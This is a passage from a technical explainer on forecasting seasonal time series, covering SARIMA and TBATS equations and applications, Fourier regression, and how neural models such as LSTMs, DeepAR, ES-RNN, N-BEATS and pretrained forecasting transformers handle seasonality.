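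The model for monthly visitors to Australia is just as easy to interpret. Its seasonality is multiplicative, with a starting factor of 1.38 for December, or 38% above the level, and 0.82 for September. γ was 0.19, so the seasonal pattern changed over time, unlike the one for cars. Analysts can also plot the three states over the whole series to see in which months the level changed.

The SARIMA model for the same car data was (1,0,1)(1,1,2)4, with an AR coefficient of 0.93 and a seasonal AR coefficient of −0.75. The AR coefficient shows that if production is up on last year in one quarter, it will probably be up in the next quarter too. The output doesn't show that third quarters are low, because the seasonal difference has removed that information. An analyst has to look at the data or plot the forecasts to see it. Buchwitz writes in *ARIMA models* that ARIMA models can capture a huge range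 of patterns, but their terms rarely correspond to a visible trend or season.

Still, some SARIMA coefficients have a practical meaning once the reader knows the equivalences. With the values that Stoffer estimated for logged airline passengers, a month that comes in 1% above forecast raises the forecasts for the next 11 months by about 0.6% and the forecast for the same month next year by about 1.04%. The standard errors show how precisely each coefficient is estimated. Coefficients are harder to interpret in a model with six or seven of them, such as the one for cement, but the analyst can still compute exactly how any forecast error would affect every later forecast.

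## How TBATS handles long and multiple seasons

ETS keeps one seasonal value for each position in the cycle and updates each value once per cycle. This is manageable for a 12-month cycle but harder for series with long cycles. *MSTL* (Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir, 2021) uses the example of half-hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, which has daily, weekly and yearly periods of 48, 336 and 17,532 half-hours. A separate value for every half-hour of the year would require 17,532 starting values, and three years of data contain only three observations of each.

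In R, the ETS function accepts seasonal periods up to 24, and the ARIMA function accepts up to 350 but usually runs out of memory above about 200 (OTexts, *Dynamic harmonic regression*). Sivakumar, Mithra and Samy (2026), in *A Fourier Based Dynamic Harmonic Regression Framework*, easily fitted SARIMA to monthly temperatures in India, but on daily Melbourne temperatures, with a period of 365, the estimation did not converge.

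Some seasonal periods are also not whole numbers. A year has 52.18 weeks, and according to *Forecasting weekly data* (2014), a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, ARIMA and ETS tend to do poorly on weekly data even when the period is rounded to 52. After five years, a 52-week pattern is almost a week out of step with the calendar.

A series can also have overlapping seasons. A North American bank counted calls every five minutes from 7:00 a.m. to 9:05 p.m. on weekdays, which gives a daily season of 169 intervals and a weekly season of 845. Turkish electricity demand has two yearly seasons, one from the Gregorian calendar (365.25 days) and one from the Islamic (Hijri) calendar (about 354.37 days), which sets the dates of religious holidays.

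De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder (2011) introduced TBATS for series with long or multiple seasons in *Forecasting time series with complex seasonal patterns using exponential smoothing*. The letters stand for trigonometric seasonality, Box-Cox transformation, ARMA errors, trend and seasonal components. The paper also describes BATS, the same model without the trigonometric part.

### Transformation, trend and errors

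The two models share these equations, apart from a difference in how the seasonal terms are indexed. With *M* seasonal periods,

$$\begin{aligned}
y_t^{(\omega)}&=\ell_{t-1}+\phi b_{t-1}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}s^{(i)}_{t-1}+d_t\\
\ell_t&=\ell_{t-1}+\phi b_{t-1}+\alpha d_t\\
b_t&=(1-\phi)\,b+\phi b_{t-1}+\beta d_t\\
d_t&=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\varphi_i d_{t-i}+\sum_{i=1}^{q}\theta_i\varepsilon_{t-i}+\varepsilon_t
\end{aligned}$$

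The left side of the first line is the observation after a Box-Cox transformation:

$$y_t^{(\omega)}=\begin{cases}(y_t^{\omega}-1)/\omega & \omega\neq 0\\ \log y_t & \omega=0\end{cases}$$

With ω = 1, the Box-Cox transformation only subtracts 1, so the seasonal swings stay additive. With ω = 0, it takes logarithms, which turns multiplicative swings into additive ones. For example, a December peak of 150 when the level is 100 and a peak of 300 when the level is 200 are both 0.41 above the level in logs. Values between 0 and 1 suit series whose swings grow with the level, but less than proportionally. The program estimates ω along with the other parameters. Reversing the transformation gives the median of the possible outcomes, not the mean, unless the user asks for a correction.

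The level and trend in TBATS work as in ETS, except that the slope of a damped trend settles at a long-run value, *b*, instead of zero.

In ETS the one-step errors should be independent, but they often aren't. For example, a heatwave can raise electricity demand for several days. TBATS therefore lets the error $d_t$ follow an ARMA process, which is a SARIMA model without differencing or seasonal terms. Part of today's forecast error then carries over into tomorrow's forecast, in addition to the corrections to the level, trend and season.

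### Seasons as rotating pairs

BATS updates each seasonal pattern as ETS does, $s^{(i)}_t=s^{(i)}_{t-m_i}+\gamma_i d_t$, with one stored value per position in the cycle. TBATS replaces those values with a sum of $k_i$ waves, called harmonics. The first completes one cycle per season, the second two, and so on. Two numbers describe each wave:

$$\begin{aligned}
s^{(i)}_t&=\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}s^{(i)}_{j,t}\\
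s^{(i)}_{j,t}&=s^{(i)}_{j,t-1}\cos\lambda^{(i)}_j+s^{*(i)}_{j,t-1}\sin\lambda^{(i)}_j+\gamma^{(i)}_1d_t\\
s^{*(i)}_{j,t}&=-s^{(i)}_{j,t-1}\sin\lambda^{(i)}_j+s^{*(i)}_{j,t-1}\cos\lambda^{(i)}_j+\gamma^{(i)}_2d_t
\end{aligned}\qquad \lambda^{(i)}_j=\frac{2\pi j}{m_i}$$

TBATS represents each harmonic of a seasonal pattern with a pair of numbers, which it rotates by a fixed angle at every step. For monthly data with a yearly season, the angle for the first harmonic is 30 degrees. If the pair starts at (10, 0), the first number falls to 8.7, 5, 0, −5, −8.7 and −10 over the next six months, then rises again. Only the first number goes into the forecast, but the second is needed to track the position in the wave.

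Suppose the first month's error is 2, with γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.05. Without the error, the pair would have moved to (8.66, −5). With it, the pair moves to (8.86, −4.9). This raises the wave's height from 10 to 10.1 and delays the next peak by about a day, because the pair has rotated slightly less. An ETS model would have changed only that month's seasonal value. In TBATS, one error adjusts the whole yearly pattern if there is a single harmonic, but with many harmonics the adjustment is concentrated around the same time of year.

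TBATS represents each season with *k* harmonics, so the season length *m* doesn't have to be a whole number. For weekly data with a yearly season, the first harmonic advances 360/52.18 = 6.9 degrees a week and completes its cycle in 52.18 weeks. Each season needs 2*k* starting values and two smoothing weights, however long it is. When *m* is even, *m*/2 harmonics can reproduce any seasonal pattern, so TBATS saves starting values by using fewer.

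### Choosing the number of harmonics

Trying every combination of harmonics would take too long for a series with two or three seasons, so De Livera and colleagues use a search.

1. Remove the trend from the first few cycles of the transformed data, and fit sine and cosine terms to what is left by ordinary regression.
2. Starting from one harmonic per season, add harmonics as long as an F-test finds the new one significant at the 0.001 level.
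3. Fit the full model with these numbers and compute its AIC.
4. Take one season at a time, hold everything else constant and add harmonics until the AIC stops falling.

The program fits the model without ARMA terms, selects an ARMA model for the residuals, and then refits everything together. It keeps the ARMA terms only if they lower the AIC, and also uses the AIC to decide whether to include a Box-Cox transformation, a trend and damping.

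### Three applications

De Livera and colleagues compared TBATS with BATS on three series, holding back the end of each for testing.

| Series | Seasonal periods | Fitting data | Test data | TBATS parameters | BATS parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gasoline supplied, weekly | 52.18 | 484 weeks | 261 weeks | 23 | 60 |
| Bank call arrivals, every five minutes | 169 and 845 | 9 weeks | 3 weeks | 102 | 1,026 |
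| Turkish electricity demand, daily | 7, 354.37 and 365.25 | 6 years | 3 years | 79 | 735 |

Almost all of the BATS parameters are seasonal starting values. They make up 1,014 (169 + 845) of the 1,026 parameters for the bank series and 726 (7 + 354 + 365) of the 735 for the Turkey series. TBATS had a lower test error than BATS on all three series.

TBATS may have forecast better than BATS because it accepts fractional periods, because it estimates fewer seasonal values, or both, and the three series partly separate these explanations. BATS had to round the periods of the gasoline and Turkish data, so some of its extra error there probably comes from seasonal patterns drifting out of alignment. A Hijri year rounded to 354 days is off by more than a day after three years, which matters for holidays that last a few days. Rounding can't explain the result for the bank data, whose periods are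 whole numbers. With nine weeks of calls, BATS has only nine observations for each of its 845 weekly values, so its estimates of them are bound to be noisy.

The evidence is limited because each series has only one test period, BATS is a weak baseline on long seasons, and the people who designed TBATS ran the comparison. The paper tested no neural model, so it doesn't show how TBATS compares with one.

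### Splitting a series into trend and seasons

A fitted TBATS model stores the level and each seasonal pattern separately, so an analyst can plot each one. The model of Turkish electricity demand splits daily demand into a trend, a weekly pattern, a Hijri yearly pattern, a Gregorian yearly pattern and a remainder. These parts add up on the transformed scale. If the Box-Cox parameter ω is 0, they multiply on the original scale.

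The weekly pattern is easy to interpret because nothing else in the model has a period near seven days. The two yearly patterns are harder to interpret because their periods are close to each other. When plotted, one is high where the other is low, but this does not necessarily mean that the Hijri year raises demand whenever the Gregorian year lowers it.

More likely, the two seasonal patterns are hard to separate in the data. The calendars drift apart by only 11 days a year. Over nine years, a sine wave with a period of 365.25 days can reproduce about three-quarters of the variance of one with a period of 354.37 days. The model can therefore make one pattern larger and offset most of the change with the other, with little effect on the forecasts. The data determine the sum of the two patterns much better than either one alone. Higher harmonics drift apart faster, so sharp features such as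 the drop around a religious holiday are easier to assign to the right calendar than a broad summer peak.

Bandara and colleagues simulated hourly series from a trend, a daily and a weekly pattern, and random noise, then measured how well several methods recovered the components. TBATS recovered both seasonal patterns more accurately than their own method, MSTL, in all six settings, but was worse on the trend in five of them. The test suited TBATS because the simulated seasons were sums of five harmonics, the form TBATS assumes.

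In a second test, which favored MSTL, Bandara and colleagues used MSTL to split real hourly demand from Victoria, treated the resulting components as the truth and reshuffled the remainder to create 100 new series. The TBATS error was more than twice that of MSTL on the daily and weekly patterns and three and a half times as large on the trend. The structure of TBATS also makes it less precise, because it estimates the components at each date from earlier data only, as a forecasting model must, whereas a pure decomposition method can also use later data.

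### Regression with Fourier terms

SARIMA can borrow the same waves. In dynamic harmonic regression, sine and cosine terms with fixed coefficients describe the season, and a non-seasonal ARIMA model describes what remains:

$$y_t=bt+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\alpha_j\sin\frac{2\pi jt}{m}+\beta_j\cos\frac{2\pi jt}{m}\right]+n_t$$

Hyndsight fits a regression and a TBATS model to weekly US gasoline data from 1991 to 2005. The regression used 12 pairs of waves and 31 parameters, while TBATS used 8 pairs and 26 parameters. Their forecasts for the next two years were almost identical.

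The main difference is that the waves in the regression are fixed, while those in TBATS can change over time. OTexts describes the fixed waves as a small drawback, since seasonal patterns are usually very stable except over long periods. The regression also accepts outside variables, such as the temperature and working-day indicator that OTexts' *Complex seasonality* uses to model Victorian electricity demand.

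The textbook also fits the regression to 33 weeks of the bank's calls, with 33 parameters. It sets the number of waves by judgement because AICc tends to include too many when the period is long. TBATS relies on the AIC, which penalises extra parameters less than AICc does, so it may also include too many.

### Where TBATS struggles

TBATS is slow to fit. Bandara and colleagues needed 2,521 seconds to run it on their 100 electricity series of about 3,600 hours each, and 7 seconds to run MSTL. To save time, an earlier edition of the textbook section, also called *Complex seasonality*, fits TBATS to only the last thousand or so bank calls observations, which cover about six working days, barely more than one weekly cycle.

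The Box-Cox transformation needs positive data, but many products have zero sales on some days. One solution is to add a constant to the whole series before transforming it, as *Don't Learn the Shape* (Honda, 2026) does for FLAIR, another seasonal forecasting method.

Smooth waves fit short events poorly. If demand drops on a single day each year, the closest fit with 20 harmonics and a period of 365 reproduces only 41/365, or 11%, of the drop, and spreads ripples over the rest of the year. Adding harmonics helps, but each one adds two parameters. Some events also have no fixed period. *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, lists Easter, the Chinese New Year and monthly paydays among them. A regression can mark these dates with an indicator variable, but the common TBATS software can't because it takes no outside variables.

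TBATS adds its seasonal patterns together. In hourly data, a weekly period of 168 lets Sunday evenings differ from Monday evenings, which a SARIMA model with a period of 24 can't represent. But TBATS has no term for a daily pattern that changes shape between winter and summer, so it can only adapt to the change gradually.

Leaving out the weather can make TBATS forecasts much less accurate. In *Two-Stage Models for Forecasting Time Series with Multiple Seasonality*, Lakshmanan and Das (2017) forecast New York's average daily electricity load for 2014 from data up to the end of 2013. TBATS with weekly and yearly seasons had an average error of 3.4% on the data used for fitting and 10.05% on 2014. Dropping the yearly season reduced the 2014 error to 9.44%. A seasonal ARIMA model with weather variables had an error of 6.16%, but it appears to have used the actual temperatures for 2014, which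 no forecaster would know a year ahead. When Lakshmanan and Das first removed the effect of the weather by regression and applied TBATS to the residuals, the error was 6.20%, nearly the same as for ARIMA.

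## How neural sequence models forecast a seasonal series

SARIMA, ETS and TBATS describe the season explicitly, using a seasonal difference, a list of seasonal values and a set of waves respectively. Most neural networks have no such description and must learn the season from data. A network is a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the results, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The nonlinear function lets the effect of one input depend on the others. A network can therefore learn how hourly electricity demand differs between weekdays and weekends, which a SARIMA model with a period of 24 misses.

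A neural model starts with random weights. Training repeatedly measures the forecast error on past data and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This procedure, called gradient descent, needs far more data than one seasonal series contains. Five years of monthly sales, for example, are only 60 numbers. This is the main reason neural forecasting models are usually global, meaning that one model is trained on many series.

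### One monthly series, step by step

Suppose a shop has 60 months of sales, averaging 200 a month with a peak of about 300 every December, and wants to forecast the next 12 months. Most neural models follow roughly these steps.

1. Cut the history into windows. Each window has an input part, say 15 months, and a target part, the 12 months that follow. Sliding the window forward one month at a time gives 60 − 27 + 1 = 34 training examples.
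2. Rescale the values. Dividing by the shop's average turns a December of 300 into 1.5. Many models then take logarithms, which gives 0.41.
3. Pass the 15 inputs through the network, which returns a forecast for the 12 target months.
4. Compare the forecast with the target, adjust the weights, and repeat with other windows, most of them from other series.
5. After training, feed in the latest 15 months and reverse the rescaling.

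Rescaling lets the network apply what it learns from one series to another. A supermarket that averages 20,000 and sells 30,000 in December produces the same input, 1.5, as the small shop. But a careless choice of scale loses information. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) gives the example of rescaling every series to the range from 0 to 1, which makes a series that grew from 100 to 110 look like one that grew from 100 to 200.

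In step 3, a network can forecast one month at a time, treating each forecast as an observation when it makes the next, as SARIMA does, or it can output all 12 months at once. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara compared the two approaches in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) and found forecasting month by month significantly less accurate, because each error feeds into the next forecast. For each month, the network can output a single number, a set of quantiles, or the mean and spread of a probability distribution.

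With 1,000 shops, step 1 produces 34,000 examples to train one set of weights. Sharing weights helps on some datasets but not on others. Hewamalage and colleagues also fitted a plain linear regression on past values, using either a separate equation for each series or a single equation for all of them. On daily views of 997 Wikipedia pages, the shared equation had an sMAPE of 47.5%, compared with 56.8% for the separate equations. On the 48,000 monthly series of M4, which come from many unrelated sources, the shared equation was slightly worse, at 13.8% compared with 13.5%.

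### How a recurrent network carries a season

A recurrent network reads a series in time order and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. The basic version is

$$h_t=\sigma(W h_{t-1}+V x_t+b)$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, and *W*, *V* and *b* are weights that stay the same at every step. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A further layer turns the hidden state into a forecast.

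TBATS works much like a recurrent network. For monthly data with a yearly season, its rotating pair is a hidden state of two numbers, and its *W* is a 30-degree rotation plus a correction for the latest error. TBATS calculates the angle from the seasonal period, while a recurrent network has to learn suitable weights, and nothing in its design favors a period of 12.

The basic network also loses old information quickly. If each monthly update keeps 80% of the old state, only about 7% of last December's influence is left a year later. The training signal shrinks in the same way as it passes back through the steps, so the network has difficulty learning to use last December's value.

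The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem with a second store, the cell state *C*:

$$C_t=f_t\odot C_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde C_t,\qquad f_t=\sigma(W_f h_{t-1}+V_f x_t+b_f)$$

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state the network keeps, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new candidate $\tilde C_t$ it adds. If a forget gate stays at 0.98, 78% of a stored value remains after 12 months. The gates depend on the data, so the network can hold a value for most of the year and release it when the pattern suggests that December is near. In the tests by Hewamalage and colleagues, LSTMs ranked best and basic recurrent networks worst, though the difference was not statistically significant.

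Designers also make forecasting easier by giving the network a window of past values at each step instead of a single value. With a 15-month window, the inputs include the value from the same month of last year, so the hidden state doesn't have to store it.

DeepAR, a recurrent model from Amazon, produces a probability distribution instead of a single forecast. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, define its hidden state for series *i* as

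$$h_{i,t}=h(h_{i,t-1},\,z_{i,t-1},\,x_{i,t})$$

Here $z_{i,t-1}$ is the previous observation, $x_{i,t}$ contains outside variables such as the week of the year, and the function *h* is a stack of LSTM layers. The network computes the parameters of a distribution from the hidden state. For sales counts, this is the negative binomial, with mean μ and variance μ + αμ². If the network returns μ = 10 and α = 0.2, the variance is 30. The program draws a random value from this distribution, say 14, feeds it back as if it were the observation, and repeats this step to the end of the horizon. The forecast quantiles are estimated from many such paths, much as they are when multiplicative ETS models are simulated.

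DeepAR gets its information about dates from outside variables, such as a calendar variable for the month. Its training windows start at arbitrary points, so a value's position in the window does not show whether it is from March or December. Because DeepAR shares its weights across series, it can forecast a December peak for a product with no December in its own history, using what it learned from similar products. ETS cannot do this for a single new series.

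Salinas and colleagues also had to deal with a few Amazon products selling far more than the rest. They divide each series by one plus its average. They also sample training windows with probability proportional to that number, because uniform sampling would rarely pick the best-selling products.

DeepAR trains on actual past values, but when it forecasts, it uses values it has sampled itself as inputs for later steps. Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from this mismatch, whereas Hewamalage and colleagues' comparison of output methods suggests that it can make forecasts less accurate. The two studies used different networks and data, so they may disagree only because the harm varies with these choices.

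### Removing the season before training

An analyst can remove the season before training so that the network does not have to learn it. The analyst splits each series into trend, season and remainder, trains the network on the trend and remainder, and adds the season back to the forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation* (2020) describes an alternative in which the network receives the original data with the extracted season as an extra input.

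Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether neural networks need data with the seasonality removed. According to *LSTM-MSNet* (2019), a paper on series with several seasonal periods, early studies held that networks could model seasonality themselves, while later ones advised removing it first. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) suggests that removing it matters less when the network receives calendar variables or when the series share a seasonal pattern.

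Hewamalage and colleagues tested 36 combinations of recurrent network and training method on six datasets. In one set of runs they took logarithms and removed a fixed seasonal pattern from each series, and in the other they left the seasonality in. They gave the networks no calendar variables. The table compares the mean sMAPE, in percent, of their recommended LSTM configuration with that of automatic ETS and ARIMA.

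| Data | Series | LSTM, season removed | LSTM, season left in | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIF 2016, monthly, mostly artificial | 72 | 10.40 | 15.27 | 11.88 | 11.70 |
| M3, monthly | 1,428 | 14.44 | 17.97 | 14.14 | 14.25 |
| M4, monthly | 48,000 | 14.13 | 17.71 | 13.53 | 13.08 |
| Tourism, monthly | 366 | 21.12 | 25.24 | 19.02 | 19.74 |
| UK cash machine withdrawals, daily | 111 | 21.61 | 26.28 | 21.57 | 25.91 |
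| Wikipedia page views, daily | 997 | 47.14 | 45.90 | 53.50 | 47.96 |

Removing seasonality cut the LSTM's error by 16% to 32% on the four monthly datasets. Leaving it in was slightly better on the Wikipedia data, but those series are barely seasonal. On the cash machine data, which are strongly seasonal, the benefit of removing seasonality depended on the length of the LSTM's input. With seasonality left in, extending the input from nine days to 70 reduced the error from 26.28% to 22.66%, close to the 21.54% the LSTM reached with seasonality removed. Across all the networks, the two approaches did not differ significantly on the cash machine data.

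Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks can learn a seasonal pattern unaided when all the series have similar seasonal patterns, equal lengths and the same start and end dates. The cash machine series meet these conditions, since they share a weekly pattern and cover the same days. But each also has 105 weekly cycles, while no monthly M3 series has more than 10.5 yearly cycles, so the number of cycles could explain the result equally well.

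Networks trained on deseasonalised data also had each window rescaled by its latest trend value, while the others used one average for the whole series. Part of the gap on the monthly data may therefore come from the scaling rather than the deseasonalising.

Even with seasonality removed from the data, no network was significantly more accurate than both ETS and ARIMA on any of the four monthly datasets, although some had a lower average error.

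These results are for small networks, with hidden states of 20 to 50 numbers, trained from scratch on one dataset at a time. Other designs put the seasonal adjustment inside the model, or give larger networks a much longer history.

### ES-RNN: smoothing and a network trained together

Smyl built ES-RNN, the hybrid that won the M4 competition, because he was dissatisfied with deseasonalising as a separate first step. Standard decomposition methods are least reliable near the end of a series, the part that matters most for forecasting, and they were not designed to prepare data for a network. His earlier networks for M3 deseasonalised the data first, and they beat classical methods on yearly series but not on monthly ones.

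ES-RNN uses exponential smoothing for the adjustment. For a series with seasonal period *m*, level ℓ and seasonal factor *s*, the formulas in Smyl are

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t&=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}\\
s_{t+m}&=\beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\beta)\,s_t
\end{aligned}$$

These are the Holt-Winters equations with multiplicative seasonality and no trend, since the network supplies the trend. (Here β is the seasonal smoothing weight, written γ in ETS.) The network receives the logarithm of each value in its input window after division by the latest level and by the seasonal factor for that month. Its output for *h* steps ahead becomes a forecast through

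$$\hat y_{t+h}=\exp(\text{NN}(x)_h)\cdot \ell_t\cdot s_{t+h}$$

Suppose the small shop has a level of 200 and a December factor of 1.5, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and sells 330 in December. The deseasonalised value is 330/1.5 = 220, so the level rises to 0.3 × 220 + 0.7 × 200 = 206. The factor for next December becomes 0.2 × 330/206 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.52. The latest input to the network is log(330/(206 × 1.5)) = 0.066, because December sales were nearly 7% above the updated level times the old December factor. If the network returns 0.02 for January and the January factor is 0.8, the forecast is e^0.02 × 206 × 0.8 = 168.

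In ES-RNN, each monthly series has its own 12 starting seasonal factors and two smoothing weights, while all series share the network's weights. Training adjusts all of these together. Because the smoothing formulas are part of the forecast calculation, the program can work out how a slightly higher value of the smoothing weight α would change the error for a series, and adjust α accordingly. Training therefore tunes α to give the network the most useful input, whereas ETS fits α to one series under its own equations.

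Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018), in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, give another reason for giving each series its own parameters. Networks trained across many series tend to average their responses too much, so their forecasts do not reflect each series enough.

The shared network is a stack of dilated LSTMs, whose layers can read the hidden state from several steps back instead of only from the previous step. For monthly data, the layers use lags of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, so one layer directly reads its own state from a year earlier. Ordinary LSTM layers did slightly worse in Smyl's tests.

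Training also penalises fluctuations in the level. If the level rises and falls with the season, it contains part of the pattern that belongs in the seasonal component, and the network starts to fit that pattern. Smyl found that this penalty substantially improved accuracy and thinks the method might not have won the M4 competition without it.

ES-RNN did less well on daily and weekly data. Smyl later found that the smoothing weights were still changing when training ended, and that letting them change three times as fast raised accuracy to the level of the best benchmarks. ES-RNN also can't forecast a new series until someone fits its smoothing weights and starting factors.

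### N-BEATS: blocks that pass on the remainder

N-BEATS has no hidden state, seasonal adjustment or rescaling of inputs. Oreshkin and colleagues wanted to find out how far a network without any components made for time series could go. The model takes a window of past values as one long list and passes it through a chain of blocks. Each block has four ReLU layers and produces two outputs. One is a partial forecast $\hat y_\ell$, and the other, the backcast $\hat x_\ell$, is the block's reconstruction of its own input. The next block receives what the backcast left unexplained, and the final forecast is the sum of the partial ones:

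$$x_{\ell}=x_{\ell-1}-\hat x_{\ell-1},\qquad \hat y=\sum_{\ell}\hat y_\ell$$

Two blocks could forecast the quarterly series from the first worked example as follows. Block 1 takes both years of data, reconstructs the average of each year, 110 and 115, and forecasts 120 for every quarter of year 3. Block 2 receives the remainder and repeats the remainder's latest cycle.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
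| Year 2, input to block 1 | 104 | 126 | 92 | 138 |
| Year 2, backcast of block 1 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| Year 2, input to block 2 | −11 | 11 | −23 | 23 |
| Year 3, forecast of block 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Year 3, forecast of block 2 | −11 | 11 | −23 | 23 |
| Year 3, sum | 109 | 131 | 97 | 143 |

The sum equals the growth rule's forecast. The standard version of N-BEATS doesn't require its blocks to divide the forecast this way. Each block produces its outputs by adding up waveforms it learned in training, and Oreshkin and colleagues could see no structure in those waveforms. Only the interpretable version is designed to separate trend from season.

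N-BEATS learns the season from long input windows, two to seven times the length of the forecast horizon. For monthly M4 data, that means 36 to 126 months, or at least three yearly cycles, while the monthly windows of Hewamalage and colleagues covered at most 23 months. N-BEATS scored better than ES-RNN on M4 after the contest, so removing the season first is not essential, even for series with many different seasonal patterns. It is hard to say how much the longer windows contributed, because the published N-BEATS forecasts are the median of 180 separately trained networks with different window lengths, training losses and random starting weights.

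### Attention over patches

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, process a sequence through attention. Each item in the sequence produces three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. An item's query is compared with every key, and the comparison scores become weights that add up to 1:

$$w_{j}=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_i\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}$$

where *d* is the length of the lists. The item's new representation is the average of all the values with these weights. If three past items have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. When a seasonal forecast is for a Monday, useful weights put most of the emphasis on earlier Mondays.

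Attention does not always capture seasonality by itself. Hewamalage and colleagues describe experiments by Cinar and colleagues (2017) in which an attention method borrowed from machine translation gave more weight to steps closer to the forecast origin, regardless of the season. After the researchers added a trainable term for each step's position relative to the period, the weights rose at multiples of the period, and the revised method outperformed the other models on five of six datasets.

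Comparing every time step with every other takes a lot of computation on long histories. A history of 2,048 hours has about 4.2 million pairs. PatchTST, a transformer for forecasting, therefore cuts the series into patches of consecutive values and treats each patch as one item (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026, *t0*). With patches of 32 values, 2,048 hours become 64 items and about 4,100 pairs. A small network, the embedding, first turns each patch into the list of numbers that the transformer works with.

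Patches suit long, frequently sampled series better than short monthly ones. The shop's 60 months fill less than two patches of 32 months, so attention has almost no patches to compare, and the embedding has to capture the yearly pattern within each patch.

### Pretrained models

PatchTST, N-BEATS and DeepAR need training on the dataset they will forecast. A pretrained model, also called a time series foundation model, can forecast a new series without further training. It takes the past values of the series, called the context, and returns a forecast, with its weights unchanged. It can do this because it was trained on series with many different periods to continue whatever pattern the context contains.

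Meyer and colleagues list models ranging in size from 2.4 million weights (Lag-Llama) to 2.45 billion (the largest Toto 2). The table compares three well-known families.

| | TimesFM-3 (Google) | Chronos-2 (Amazon) | TiRex |
|---|---|---|---|
| How patches exchange information over time | Attention to earlier patches only | Attention in both directions | xLSTM, a newer form of the LSTM |
| Training task | Fill in or continue blanked stretches of patches | Forecast the later part of each example | Fill in or continue blanked stretches of patches |
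| Training data | Over a trillion values: public datasets, Wikipedia views, Google searches, synthetic series | Includes synthetic groups of related series | Includes synthetic series |
| Output | Nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 21 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99 | Fixed quantiles (TiRex-2) |

TimesFM-3 has 330 million weights in 20 layers and uses patches of 32 values, according to Ebrahim and colleagues. Its point forecast is the median. Its outer quantiles are 0.1 and 0.9, so the widest interval it gives directly is 80%, whereas Chronos-2 also gives a 98% interval. Developers increasingly choose quantiles at fixed levels because they take less computation than DeepAR's random paths. But separate quantiles for each month do not show whether a high December would make a high January more likely, which matters to a planner who needs the total for the season.

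Pretrained models have to cope with any scale and with extreme values. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean μ of the context, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies an inverse hyperbolic sine, as Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, describe:

$$\tilde y_t=\sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{y_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose a shop's monthly sales have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40. December sales of 300 are 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which the inverse hyperbolic sine transforms to 1.65. A data-entry error 25 standard deviations above the mean becomes 3.91, only 2.4 times the December value.

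In plain univariate forecasting, models such as TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 are not given the seasonal period. In their simulations, Ebrahim and colleagues gave the classical methods the correct period of 12 but gave TimesFM-3 only the raw data, which is how people ordinarily use the two kinds of model. With 24 months of data, TimesFM-3's input was one partly filled patch. Chronos-2 can take outside variables, such as calendar information, and can use related series in the same batch as extra evidence about the season.

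Large pretrained networks have weakened the case for deseasonalising. On 1,000 of M4's monthly series, TimesFM-3 without seasonal adjustment was about as accurate as the entries ranked fifth to seventh in the contest, whereas the recurrent networks needed deseasonalising on this kind of data. Data leakage may have made TimesFM-3 look more accurate than it is.

### Design choices that affect which periods a model follows

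Patch size can hide a period. If hourly data with a daily pattern are split into 16-hour patches, successive patches start at midnight, 4 p.m., 8 a.m. and midnight again. The sequence of patches therefore repeats every 48 hours, although the data repeat every 24. With daily data, a weekly pattern and 16-day patches, the sequence repeats only every 112 days. The network can learn to match patches that start at different points in the cycle, but this is harder than copying an earlier patch. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) call this distortion aliasing in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*.

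Large patches also bias a model toward slow movements. Yu and colleagues trained two versions of Chronos-Bolt, an earlier Amazon model, one with patches of 1 value and one with patches of 16. On a signal combining a slow and a fast wave, the version with patches of 16 largely missed the fast wave. Its attention weights went mostly to slow patterns, probably because fast movements in real data are often noise. The same bias helps with noisy data. When the researchers added many outliers to a simple wave, the version with larger patches gave better forecasts.

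Yu and colleagues found that models that read the whole context in both directions preserved periodic patterns better than those that read only forwards. This favours Chronos-2 over TimesFM-3 in principle, though the study predates TimesFM-3. They also found that a special marker that Chronos-Bolt adds to its input can disrupt the periodic pattern in the context if the other patches can attend to it. Chronos-2 places a similar marker between the context and the future.

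The embedding determines how well a model separates patterns of different sizes. The original Chronos rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels and treats the levels like words, while most later models use a continuous function. In tests by Yu and colleagues, both kinds of model followed a large pattern, but only Chronos also reproduced a small, fine one on top of it. Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai, which all use continuous embeddings, got worse at the small pattern as the difference in size grew. A seasonal series can have the same structure, such as a modest weekly cycle on top of a large yearly one.

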